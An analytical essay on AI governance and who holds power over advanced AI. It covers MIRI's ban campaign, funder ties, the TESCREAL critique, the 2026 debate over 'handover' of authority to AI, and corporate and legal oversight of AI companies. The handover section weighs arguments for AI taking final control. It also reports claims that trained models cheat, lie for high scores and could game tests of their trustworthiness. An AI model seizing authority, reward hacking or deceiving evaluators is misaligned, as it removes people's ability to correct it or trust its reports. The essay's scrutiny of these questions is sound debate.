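MIRI gave up on building such an AI. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would now prioritise policy and public communication. It has since campaigned for an international ban on superintelligence that would apply to every developer.

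MIRI's proposed ban answers much of the charge that the group is seeking power, because under the ban neither MIRI nor its friends would own a powerful AI. The ban also passes the test Yudkowsky set in 2004, because it is a rule he would want his most dangerous rivals to follow.

But to enforce a ban, inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what people do with them, and governments would have to punish anyone who cheated. Ngo complained in 2024 that MIRI had become an advocacy group for policies that strongly centralise power. He also thought most proposals for safety regulation would make safety experts the judges of which models are allowed. How serious this is depends on who appoints the inspectors and who can overrule them. Expert advice is normal in regulation, but it becomes a problem when the experts all come from one small community and nobody else can check their work.

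As far as one commenter on Ngo's 2024 post could tell, MIRI changed its mind only because it concluded that the technical problem was too hard. The commenter had never seen MIRI say that a small team would be wrong to seize an overwhelming advantage for a good purpose. On that account, MIRI would still switch on an AI if someone handed it one that it could prove was safe. MIRI's support for a ban is good evidence of what it wants now, but it doesn't show what MIRI would do in that situation.

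### Money, shares and board seats

Most of the money for AI safety has come from a few technology fortunes. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Open Philanthropy's funds. Jaan Tallinn has been another large donor, and Sam Bankman-Fried was one until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022.

Open Philanthropy's best-documented purchase of influence was its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, with which Karnofsky got a seat on the board. It also gave $3.75 million to MIRI and almost $10 million to university groups that year, according to *What just happened?*. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

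Open Philanthropy's grant made up more than a fifth of all the donations OpenAI received, because OpenAI collected only a fraction of what its founders had announced. The grant gave safety-minded people some power over the company. Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021, but the failed attempt to remove Altman showed how limited that power was.

The ties to other companies are just as close. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel at an event that Thiel and MIRI co-hosted, and Thiel's fund became an early investor in DeepMind. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which Moskovitz joined. Bankman-Fried invested about $500 million in Anthropic the next year. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025. Ngo describes the company as implicitly the cultural, financial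 and leadership centre of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the safety community's members and donors came from that movement.

Safety groups and AI companies influence each other. A donor who owns shares in an AI company gets richer as it grows, and a researcher who hopes to work there has a reason not to criticise it. In another *What just happened?* post, Ngo admits that he joined OpenAI largely for money, prestige and closeness to power. He also found that he had once downvoted a critical post, probably because he feared it would alienate OpenAI, and he now calls his former self sycophantic.

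### Fellows in government

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that chooses and trains the fellows. Some worked for committees that were about to write AI rules. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing Washington's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also said the licensing it favoured would help OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

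Horizon replied that it did not exist to promote particular policies. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for some of the American Association for the Advancement of Science's AI fellows in Congress. Outside funding for congressional fellows is an old practice, and the association has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s. Congress has few technical staff, so outsiders will usually pay for the expertise.

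That makes Horizon's programme less unusual, but it doesn't settle whether the fellows changed any decisions. Politico showed who paid them and where they worked. Showing that they influenced policy would take cases in which a fellow's office adopted a position it would otherwise have rejected. Congress has so far passed no law requiring licences for advanced models, which doesn't suggest that safety groups have captured it. The stronger complaint is that voters may never learn who pays the person drafting a senator's questions, even though they can see which groups the senator meets in public.

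Other groups have worked more openly. ControlAI, a campaign group, asks British politicians to publicly support binding regulation. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the group briefed more than 150 of them in little more than a year, and that 112 gave their support. The campaign compiled those figures itself. This kind of lobbying comes closer to Ngo's idea of legitimacy, because constituents can hold a politician to a public position. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that such efforts began too late. It describes a technical community that warned of the danger before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action.

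### Ngo's harsher verdict

Ngo (2025) developed his argument in a published talk, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*. He argued that the movement now operated at a scale where well-meant mistakes could do great harm, and that its members needed better political judgement and stronger personal virtues. One reply was that "be virtuous" doesn't tell anybody what to do. Another was that Ngo was wrong to say left-leaning safety advocates neglected the danger of concentrated power, given the American left's campaigns against technology monopolies. Ngo agreed about corporate power but thought people close to government found it hard to oppose the growth of the state.

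By August 2026 he had gone much further, arguing in *What just happened?* that safety researchers had helped to start the race they feared. One of his main examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed it for language models as a step towards supervising much stronger AI. It then became part of ChatGPT, which brought billions of dollars into the field.

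Christiano, who worked on training models with human feedback, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo responds by citing an OpenAI result in which people preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only by imitation. Another researcher cautioned that the small model had probably learned to suit the people who rated it, so the result may overstate the benefit of human feedback.

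Ngo is also scathing about the argument that faster progress now would make later progress less sudden, because researchers would already have used up the easy improvements. That argument works only if something else, such as a shortage of chips, will slow AI down later. He found people in AI safety arguing for faster progress on algorithms, investment and chips, each assuming that a shortage of something else would remain.

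He concluded that the alignment community had "lost any moral right to try to gain power on altruistic grounds". In his view, people who keep achieving the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power, and neither should a community that won't hold them to account. He considered alignment researchers more conscientious than other elites, and he did not claim to know that speeding up AI had been bad for the world. He asked researchers to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, to admit when those beliefs prove false, and to be willing to give up money and influence.

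One reply, *Pragmatisation the way forward*, agrees with much of the diagnosis but rejects the proposed solution. It argues that better norms among researchers will achieve little unless other people work with governments and investors, and that politicians may now be ready to act. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues that the community had too little power. If safety-minded staff must make up half of a company's workforce to win a dispute but make up only 5%, holding their leaders to account won't change the result.

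Ngo praises Kokotajlo for integrity, but a commenter on Ngo's post objected that people noticed Kokotajlo's resignation because he had first joined OpenAI. The commenter argued that someone who refused to join at all would have got no credit and probably no audience.

The history Ngo tells is a good reason to distrust anyone who says "give us power, because we mean well". It is a weaker reason for safety groups to avoid power altogether, since he knows of no similar community that would have resisted the same temptations. If safety groups all stepped back, companies and governments would keep the power they have. His demands make more sense as conditions other people should set for giving safety groups money or influence, and for letting them keep it.

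### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres distrust the whole project. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, they trace the pursuit of superhuman AI to a family of ideologies. The acronym stands for:

- transhumanism, the aim of improving human beings through technology
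- extropianism, an especially optimistic version of it from the 1990s
- singularitarianism, the hope of bringing about the Singularity
- cosmism, which looks forward to intelligence spreading through the universe
- rationalism, the project of better reasoning that grew up around LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies share people, donors and ideas, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. They say that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both make superhuman AI seem all-important, which helps its builders gather power and draws attention away from the people they already harm, such as badly paid data workers. They also argue that nobody can properly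 test a system that is supposed to do everything, and that engineers should build AI for specific purposes instead.

The critique is right about many of the connections. Yudkowsky took part in extropian discussions before he founded the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Ideology also explains the early history better than profit does. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that when he joined DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met there still considered its mission to build general intelligence eccentric. It took believers to fund something that most experts dismissed. Today profit is a sufficient explanation, and many people at Google and Meta work on advanced AI without having read any of this philosophy.

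The link to eugenics is weaker. A movement can adopt a term from someone, or even be founded by him, without sharing his politics. Bostrom sent a racist email to an extropian mailing list in 1996 and apologised for it in 2023. The email is a fair reason to scrutinise his ideas, but it is very weak evidence of why a safety group supports an audit law thirty years later.

Critics have mostly objected to grouping these philosophies together. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a transhumanist institute in 2023, called the idea a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible beliefs. Ozy Brennan made a similar complaint in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and accused Torres of taking thought experiments out of context. Both replies come from within the movements being criticised, though that doesn't make them wrong. Many effective altruists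 care mainly about malaria or farm animals. Even people focused on superintelligence disagree about whether to build it, and MIRI wants to forbid what OpenAI is trying to build. If the same ideology is used to explain both positions, it can't predict which one a believer will take.

Gebru and Torres could answer that the warnings helped the builders anyway. Ngo's history gives this a good deal of support, since Altman and Musk heard the arguments about danger and started OpenAI. But that is evidence about the warnings' effects, and it would be just as damaging if the people who gave them had never heard of transhumanism. The engineering argument doesn't depend on the genealogy of these ideas either, because a reader can doubt that anyone can test an all-purpose AI, whatever its builders believe.

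Torres also accuses some people in these movements of wanting digital minds to replace humanity. Most AI safety groups exist to prevent such an outcome, but a few people in AI openly say they would welcome it.

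## Do some AI developers mean to hand control to AI itself?

Few people seem to want AI to replace humanity, even among those who build it. More want humanity to survive but think AI should eventually be in charge. Handover is the deliberate transfer of final authority over society from humans to AI systems. Parekh (2026) writes in *Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* that the word "handoverism", meaning the belief that this will or should happen, was spreading through Silicon Valley in November 2026.

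Most suspicions about AI developers concern people who would rule through AI. The suspicion here is that some would hand control to the AI itself because they thought it would govern better than any human. A supporter of handover might not want personal power. He could give up his shares, welcome outside evaluators and sincerely fear dictators, and so pass the usual tests of good faith. But he would still be deciding for everyone, and he would choose the AI's values and when it took over, which is the power Hibbard worried about in 2003.

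### Tasks, successors and authority

People who argue about handing control to AI often don't distinguish between letting it do whole tasks, letting it build its successors, and giving it final authority over society.

When AI does a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, people can judge the result and take the job back.

Letting AI build its successors adds risk because each generation can pass its flaws to the next, and people may stop understanding the systems they rely on. Anthropic said in early November that it did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models without meaningful human supervision. But it told investors in its stock market filing that each Claude model speeds up work on its successor, and that Claude had written more than 90% of the code added in September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free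 will to AI* reports both statements and notes that Amodei did not say where the limit should be. The statements are compatible if people still direct and check the work.

AI has final authority if its decision stands when people disagree with it. A government could let AI draft every budget and still keep final authority, as long as parliament could reject the draft. But if parliament no longer understood the budget well enough to judge whether to reject it, much of that authority would be gone, even though nobody had voted to give it up.

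Some safeguards against coups, such as military AI that refuses illegal orders, also give AI a little authority. This is far from handing over control, because courts and legislators can still change the rules the AI follows.

A handover could also begin inside one organisation. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that an AI company might let AI make its internal decisions about research, safety and deployment, or manage its relations with governments. The company might not need anyone's permission for this, even though its decisions about which models to release affect everyone.

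### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that "a common view inside Anthropic" was that people should let superintelligent AI make some of their decisions. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions described a consensus "among some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. That is a weak claim, since a consensus among some employees could be the view of only a few.

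Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit and described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She did not say who wrote the slide.

Rival executives had already spoken against the idea without naming Anthropic. Earlier in November, Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all "agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Wang added that avoiding a handover would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

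An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied on X the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but argued that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought the same argument applied "word for word" to government by AI.

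Amodei's objection would still apply to an AI that governed better than any human, whereas an objection to AI's competence would weaken as AI improved.

Amodei also complained that the Axios article had confused AI governing with AI doing tasks. He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeated slogans about human control without building anything different (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its report (Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

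Everyone in this exchange had a commercial interest. Anthropic had new shareholders and a falling share price, and its rivals stood to gain if the public associated Anthropic with an unpopular idea.

### Does Amodei's record support his denial?

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Critics can point to several of Amodei's own remarks:

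- In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake.
- That month he also told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around".
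- His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans.

His reply did not address these remarks. It was also weak evidence against the charge, since the head of a newly listed company had every reason to deny it.

Amodei's defenders can answer that most of his remarks are about tasks, and that someone can want AI to drive ambulances without wanting it to write the traffic laws. The passage about the economy is harder to defend this way, because deciding who gets what is a large part of government. But Amodei offered it as one possibility and said that the AI's choices could be "derived from human values", an idea close to Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

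The same essay has a long section on using AI to strengthen democracy, in which AI helps citizens find common ground and compromise. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay, warns against AI companies usurping power. Amodei reads that warning as ruling out a company that seizes power and then gives it to an AI. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people made worse decisions, the principle he defended in November. Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

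The defenders have the better case about Amodei himself. If he secretly favoured government by AI, he would have had to argue against his own view in several long essays, most of them written before the subject became a problem for his company. But those essays are little evidence of what his employees want. They also don't settle cases that fall between giving AI a task and letting it govern, such as an army of autonomous weapons, which may be doing a task but also removes the soldiers who could refuse an order.

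### How many people support handover?

The most quoted estimate of support for handing control to AI comes from Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer. According to Williams, she estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it and thinks support is higher inside the AI companies. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) draws on conversations from her first three weeks in San Francisco. These can show that some people who build AI hold this view, but they are a poor basis for a percentage.

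If she had questioned 40 people chosen at random from the whole community, and 14 of them (35%) had supported handover, the true share could easily have been anywhere from about 22% to 50%. The people a newcomer meets are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

It is also unclear what counts as support for handing control to AI. Teslo's essay opens with an employee of a large AI company who expected a "hopefully benevolent" AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option and feared extinction more. Others might want a handover only after researchers had proved the AI trustworthy, or only for certain decisions.

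Ball, who calls the view the "silent consensus", told Mills that it was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, and added that some people there thought it was good, but not all. Ball works for OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and his remark also groups together people who expect a handover and people who want one. Williams, who also opposes the view, wrote in October that it was mainstream among effective altruists.

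A proper survey would need separate questions on whether people expect a handover, whether they would want one if the AI were known to be trustworthy, which decisions the handover should cover, and whether humans should be able to reverse it. Until someone carries out such a survey, the evidence supports only the claim that a noticeable minority, of unknown size, favours some form of handover.

### The argument for handover

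Supporters of handing control to AI usually assume that someone has already built a trustworthy superintelligence. An essay in Forethought's newsletter gives three reasons to put such AIs in charge. They would probably be more virtuous than people, they would make much better decisions, and they could keep up with an intelligence explosion, when hard choices would arrive faster than people could discuss them. The essay proposes that the AIs reflect on moral philosophy to make terrible moral errors less likely. People have a bad record of avoiding such errors, since slavery had respectable defenders for centuries.

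Teslo discusses an essay in which Scott Alexander, an influential blogger, describes several versions of handover. She thinks he prefers the one he calls "God". He would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" if its builders were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published a more cautious proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. AI would stay at the level of top human experts through the 2030s while researchers learned to train honest, altruistic systems and verify that they had succeeded. AI would advance to superintelligence only after 2040, and people would give it control of infrastructure and the armed forces only if they had confirmed that it was safe (ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*).

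AI could also be given only partial control. A commenter on *ai 161 part 2 every debate on ai* doubted that humans should still write economic policy once superintelligence exists, but could also imagine a good future in which one AI enforces a few hard limits, such as a ban on building rival superintelligences, and otherwise leaves people free.

In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Kokotajlo also warns about superintelligences "obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people". His warning suggests what may be the best argument for handing control to AI. If the realistic alternative is a few people commanding an all-powerful AI, an impartial AI might be a safer ruler. But a company that could build an impartial AI could also build one with a secret loyalty, and the public might be unable to tell the difference.

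### The objections

Teslo asks what democracy would mean after a handover and when most of humanity would have consented to it. Supporters could answer that people might vote for it, which would help, but voters normally know that they or their children can reverse what they decide. A permanent handover would bind people not yet born, and the majority would be giving away the minority's right to self-government as well as its own.

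The AI might also be less trustworthy than it seemed. Hubinger, the Anthropic safety lead who says there is no plan yet to align superintelligence, added that researchers "are not clearly on track" to solve the problem (Singh (2026), in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*). Christiano argued in lectures in November that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. He does not think anyone can yet count on any of the proposed fixes (Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

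This is a particular problem for handover, because a model that pursues high scores would also try to pass a test of its virtue. Suppose half of the candidate AIs are trustworthy, and the test passes all of those and one in ten of the rest. About 9% of the AIs that pass would then be untrustworthy. Voters can accept that risk when they choose a prime minister because they can remove a bad one at the next election, but they may be unable to remove an AI after handover.

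Removing an AI would get harder with time, even if it let people try. A comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* explains that people lose the ability to make large decisions when they stop making them. If the AI governs well, nothing exposes the loss, and keeping trained people in reserve looks like a waste of money. Anyone who wants to be able to take back control would therefore have to pay to keep people trained during the years when their skills seemed least necessary. There is no obvious reason to include this expense in Alexander's "God" version, though a more limited handover could include it.

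*Machine god metaphors eat your brain* objects to the whole debate, arguing that talk of good and evil machine gods discards the information people most need about AI. It also argues that the futures in the AI Futures Project's scenarios are unconvincing. This criticism is a good reason not to let the most extreme version of handover dominate the discussion, but people could also lose control to much weaker AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

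### Does anyone have another plan?

Mowshowitz claims that no AI company has a stable alternative to handing control to AI. He thinks most of their leaders know that people don't want a handover, but talk vaguely about democracy and hope somebody will work out the details later. Every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence at all, looks to him either worse than handover or unlikely to last.

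Competition is one reason an alternative might fail, because a company that waited for people to approve every important decision would fall behind a rival that let AI decide immediately.

Two researchers have publicly rejected handover. One of them, Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in 2024, disowned what Ball calls the silent consensus. This is some evidence that not everyone senior at Anthropic shares it, but a person can oppose handover without having a way to avoid it.

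Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, has sketched a way to keep humans in control. People would use AI to monitor and restrain other AI. Aligned systems would have to stay more capable than misaligned ones, so that no misaligned system became strong enough to endanger the world.

Barak at least describes what human control would require, while the executives offer only slogans. But his sketch works only if monitoring and alignment improve as fast as AI's capabilities, and he expects people to lose control on the current path. Avoiding that would require limiting the pace of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce a limit. A company that sincerely wanted to keep humans in charge could slow its own work, but it could not make its competitors do the same.

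## Who can hold the AI companies to account today?

Competitors can't make an AI company slow down, but its directors can dismiss the chief executive, its shareholders can sometimes replace directors, and governments can demand documents, impose fines or sue. Most of these powers are new, and some belong to the people they should restrain.

### OpenAI's foundation

When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has a 26% stake and can appoint and remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But Whitehead points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that many people sit on both boards, and that many of them joined after Altman's return in 2023. Because of this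 overlap, the foundation's board members are largely reviewing themselves when they review the company's directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so they could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in court. They agreed not to in return for conditions. A safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can stop the company from releasing a model. OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's head, did not sit on the company's board. This is one of the few cases in which public officials have changed how an AI company governs itself.

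Fortune (2026) reports that the corporate law scholar Jesse Fried argues the restructuring didn't solve the underlying problem. He worries that the guardians of a company's mission can bring about the opposite of what they want. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the brand announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling there. Something similar nearly happened to OpenAI's directors in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft.

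Microsoft and the other investors own most of OpenAI but can't appoint its directors. Because OpenAI needs so much money, they can influence it by refusing to provide more, but they would be more likely to use that influence to demand profits than caution.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic had to describe its structure in detail before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

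The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The four current trustees include Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. A fifth trustee seat is empty. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can remove the directors they elected but can't directly dismiss Amodei, the chief executive. They also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

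*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, said that the trust's power would grow over time. The business ethicist Kingston noted that the directors it had appointed became a majority of the board only in April 2026.

Anthropic's seven co-founders decide almost everything else. They jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes and lets them elect the other three directors. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that any four of them can direct how its votes are cast. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At the offer price of $83, four founders' ordinary shares were worth about $80 billion, or about 7% of the company's $1.1 trillion valuation, which was based on outstanding shares. Those four could outvote everyone else even after giving away most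 of their ordinary shares, as they have pledged to do.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two limits on this power. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. The share also disappears if the number of founders in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days. Otherwise, the company warned, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

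Critics had long wondered whether shareholders could overrule the trust as well. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised the company for not publishing the details. In May 2026, Whitehead wrote that a large enough majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust without the trustees' consent. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can now overrule it together. So Anthropic's leaders can override the main check on their power if their staff support them. OpenAI's staff didn't side with its board in 2023, so we can't assume that Anthropic's would.

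The prospectus shows other ties between Anthropic's leaders and those who oversee them. Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Nasdaq does not require Anthropic to have an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. It has also set up a safety and risk committee made up of the chief executive of Novartis and a former Trump White House official.

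Anthropic has a good argument for protecting itself from investors. If it delayed a profitable model because it considered the model dangerous, ordinary shareholders might want to replace the directors, and this structure stops them from doing so. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

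Suppliers can put pressure on an AI company even if they have no votes in it. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year. It has enough cash to survive a pause of several months, but one of several years would be very hard to pay for.

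### Meta and SpaceX

Meta and SpaceX each have one person who holds most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta but controls about 60% of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. For years, shareholders asked Meta at annual meetings to do more about children's safety, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

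Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. His shares also carry ten votes each and give him a clear majority of the votes. SpaceX planned to use the same kind of stock exchange exemption as Anthropic, so it would not need an independent board. Musk had earlier moved SpaceX to Texas, where the law is more favourable to directors. Texas lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3%, that shareholders must own before they can sue its directors on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's offer price, a 3% stake was worth about $53 billion.

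Nobody at Meta or SpaceX can dismiss the person in charge. Power is spread more widely at Anthropic and OpenAI, where Amodei needs the support of three other founders and Altman can lose his job if the foundation stops supporting him.

Shareholders who can't win a vote may still be able to sue. If a listed company misleads investors about a serious danger, shareholders can seek damages, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, can take action. Federal law also protects employees who report that kind of fraud. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for ignoring its public purpose. In a listed company, they need to own only $2 million of shares to do so. But judges rarely overrule directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest. Members of the public who own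 no shares couldn't use this law, even if Anthropic neglected its purpose of benefiting humanity.

### What officials can demand

Three laws deal specifically with the developers of the most capable models. All three set thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same as in California |
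| What they must provide | Technical documents, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | A published safety policy, which they must follow, and incident reports within 15 days | A published safety policy and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
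| When it applies | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission has by far the strongest powers. It can demand information, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, so a fine of 3% would be roughly $1 billion. California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of the company's third-quarter revenue.

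Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use its new powers. It opened a case against Musk's social network X under a different law in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine. An AI company might train several generations of models in that time. The Commission can act faster by ordering changes to a model, but it would be taking on a foreign company in a dispute that the American government might join.

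Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety policy, and California's attorney general can sue if the developer breaks that policy or makes seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risks. This is an improvement on a voluntary promise, but the company can rewrite the policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, although it would have required an explanation.

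The law also protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They can report dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel. The protections don't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so employees may need the company's permission to share concerns with them. This gap matters because OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had been METR's main technical contact. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has also covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

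### Investigations and lawsuits

Officials can also use older laws. On 30 September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

The FTC can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce the demand. It usually acts when a company has deceived consumers or harmed them unfairly, so it could act against a company that advertised safeguards it didn't have. A first offence normally leads to an order to change, with fines of more than $50,000 for each later violation. The orders can be severe, as in 2021, when the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures.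 But the FTC investigates in private, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case.

Courts can make companies reveal more. Musk lost his suit against OpenAI, but it put years of private emails and sworn testimony into the public record. A legal advocacy organisation sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the Hugging Face attack, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). California later sued as well, ITPro reported, and OpenAI also faces wrongful death suits from families who blame ChatGPT. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). That claim is harder to win, because courts usually require evidence of an injury that has happened or is about to happen.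 Lawsuits are therefore a better remedy for harm to particular people than for a disaster that might leave nobody able to sue.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord encourages the companies to set up internal controls during training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

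The auditor reports to an independent committee. According to Görgen, Zuckerberg said that this committee means each company's board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for ignoring them. At Meta and SpaceX, the auditor will therefore report to directors whom Zuckerberg or Musk can replace.

Little of substance has followed the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke it but didn't say what they were. Trump suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry without defining its powers. In early October, Gizmodo reported that he had named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but the title alone doesn't give Clayton any power to demand a company's documents. The clearest practical result is that OpenAI cited the accord when it signed its agreements with evaluators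 in November.

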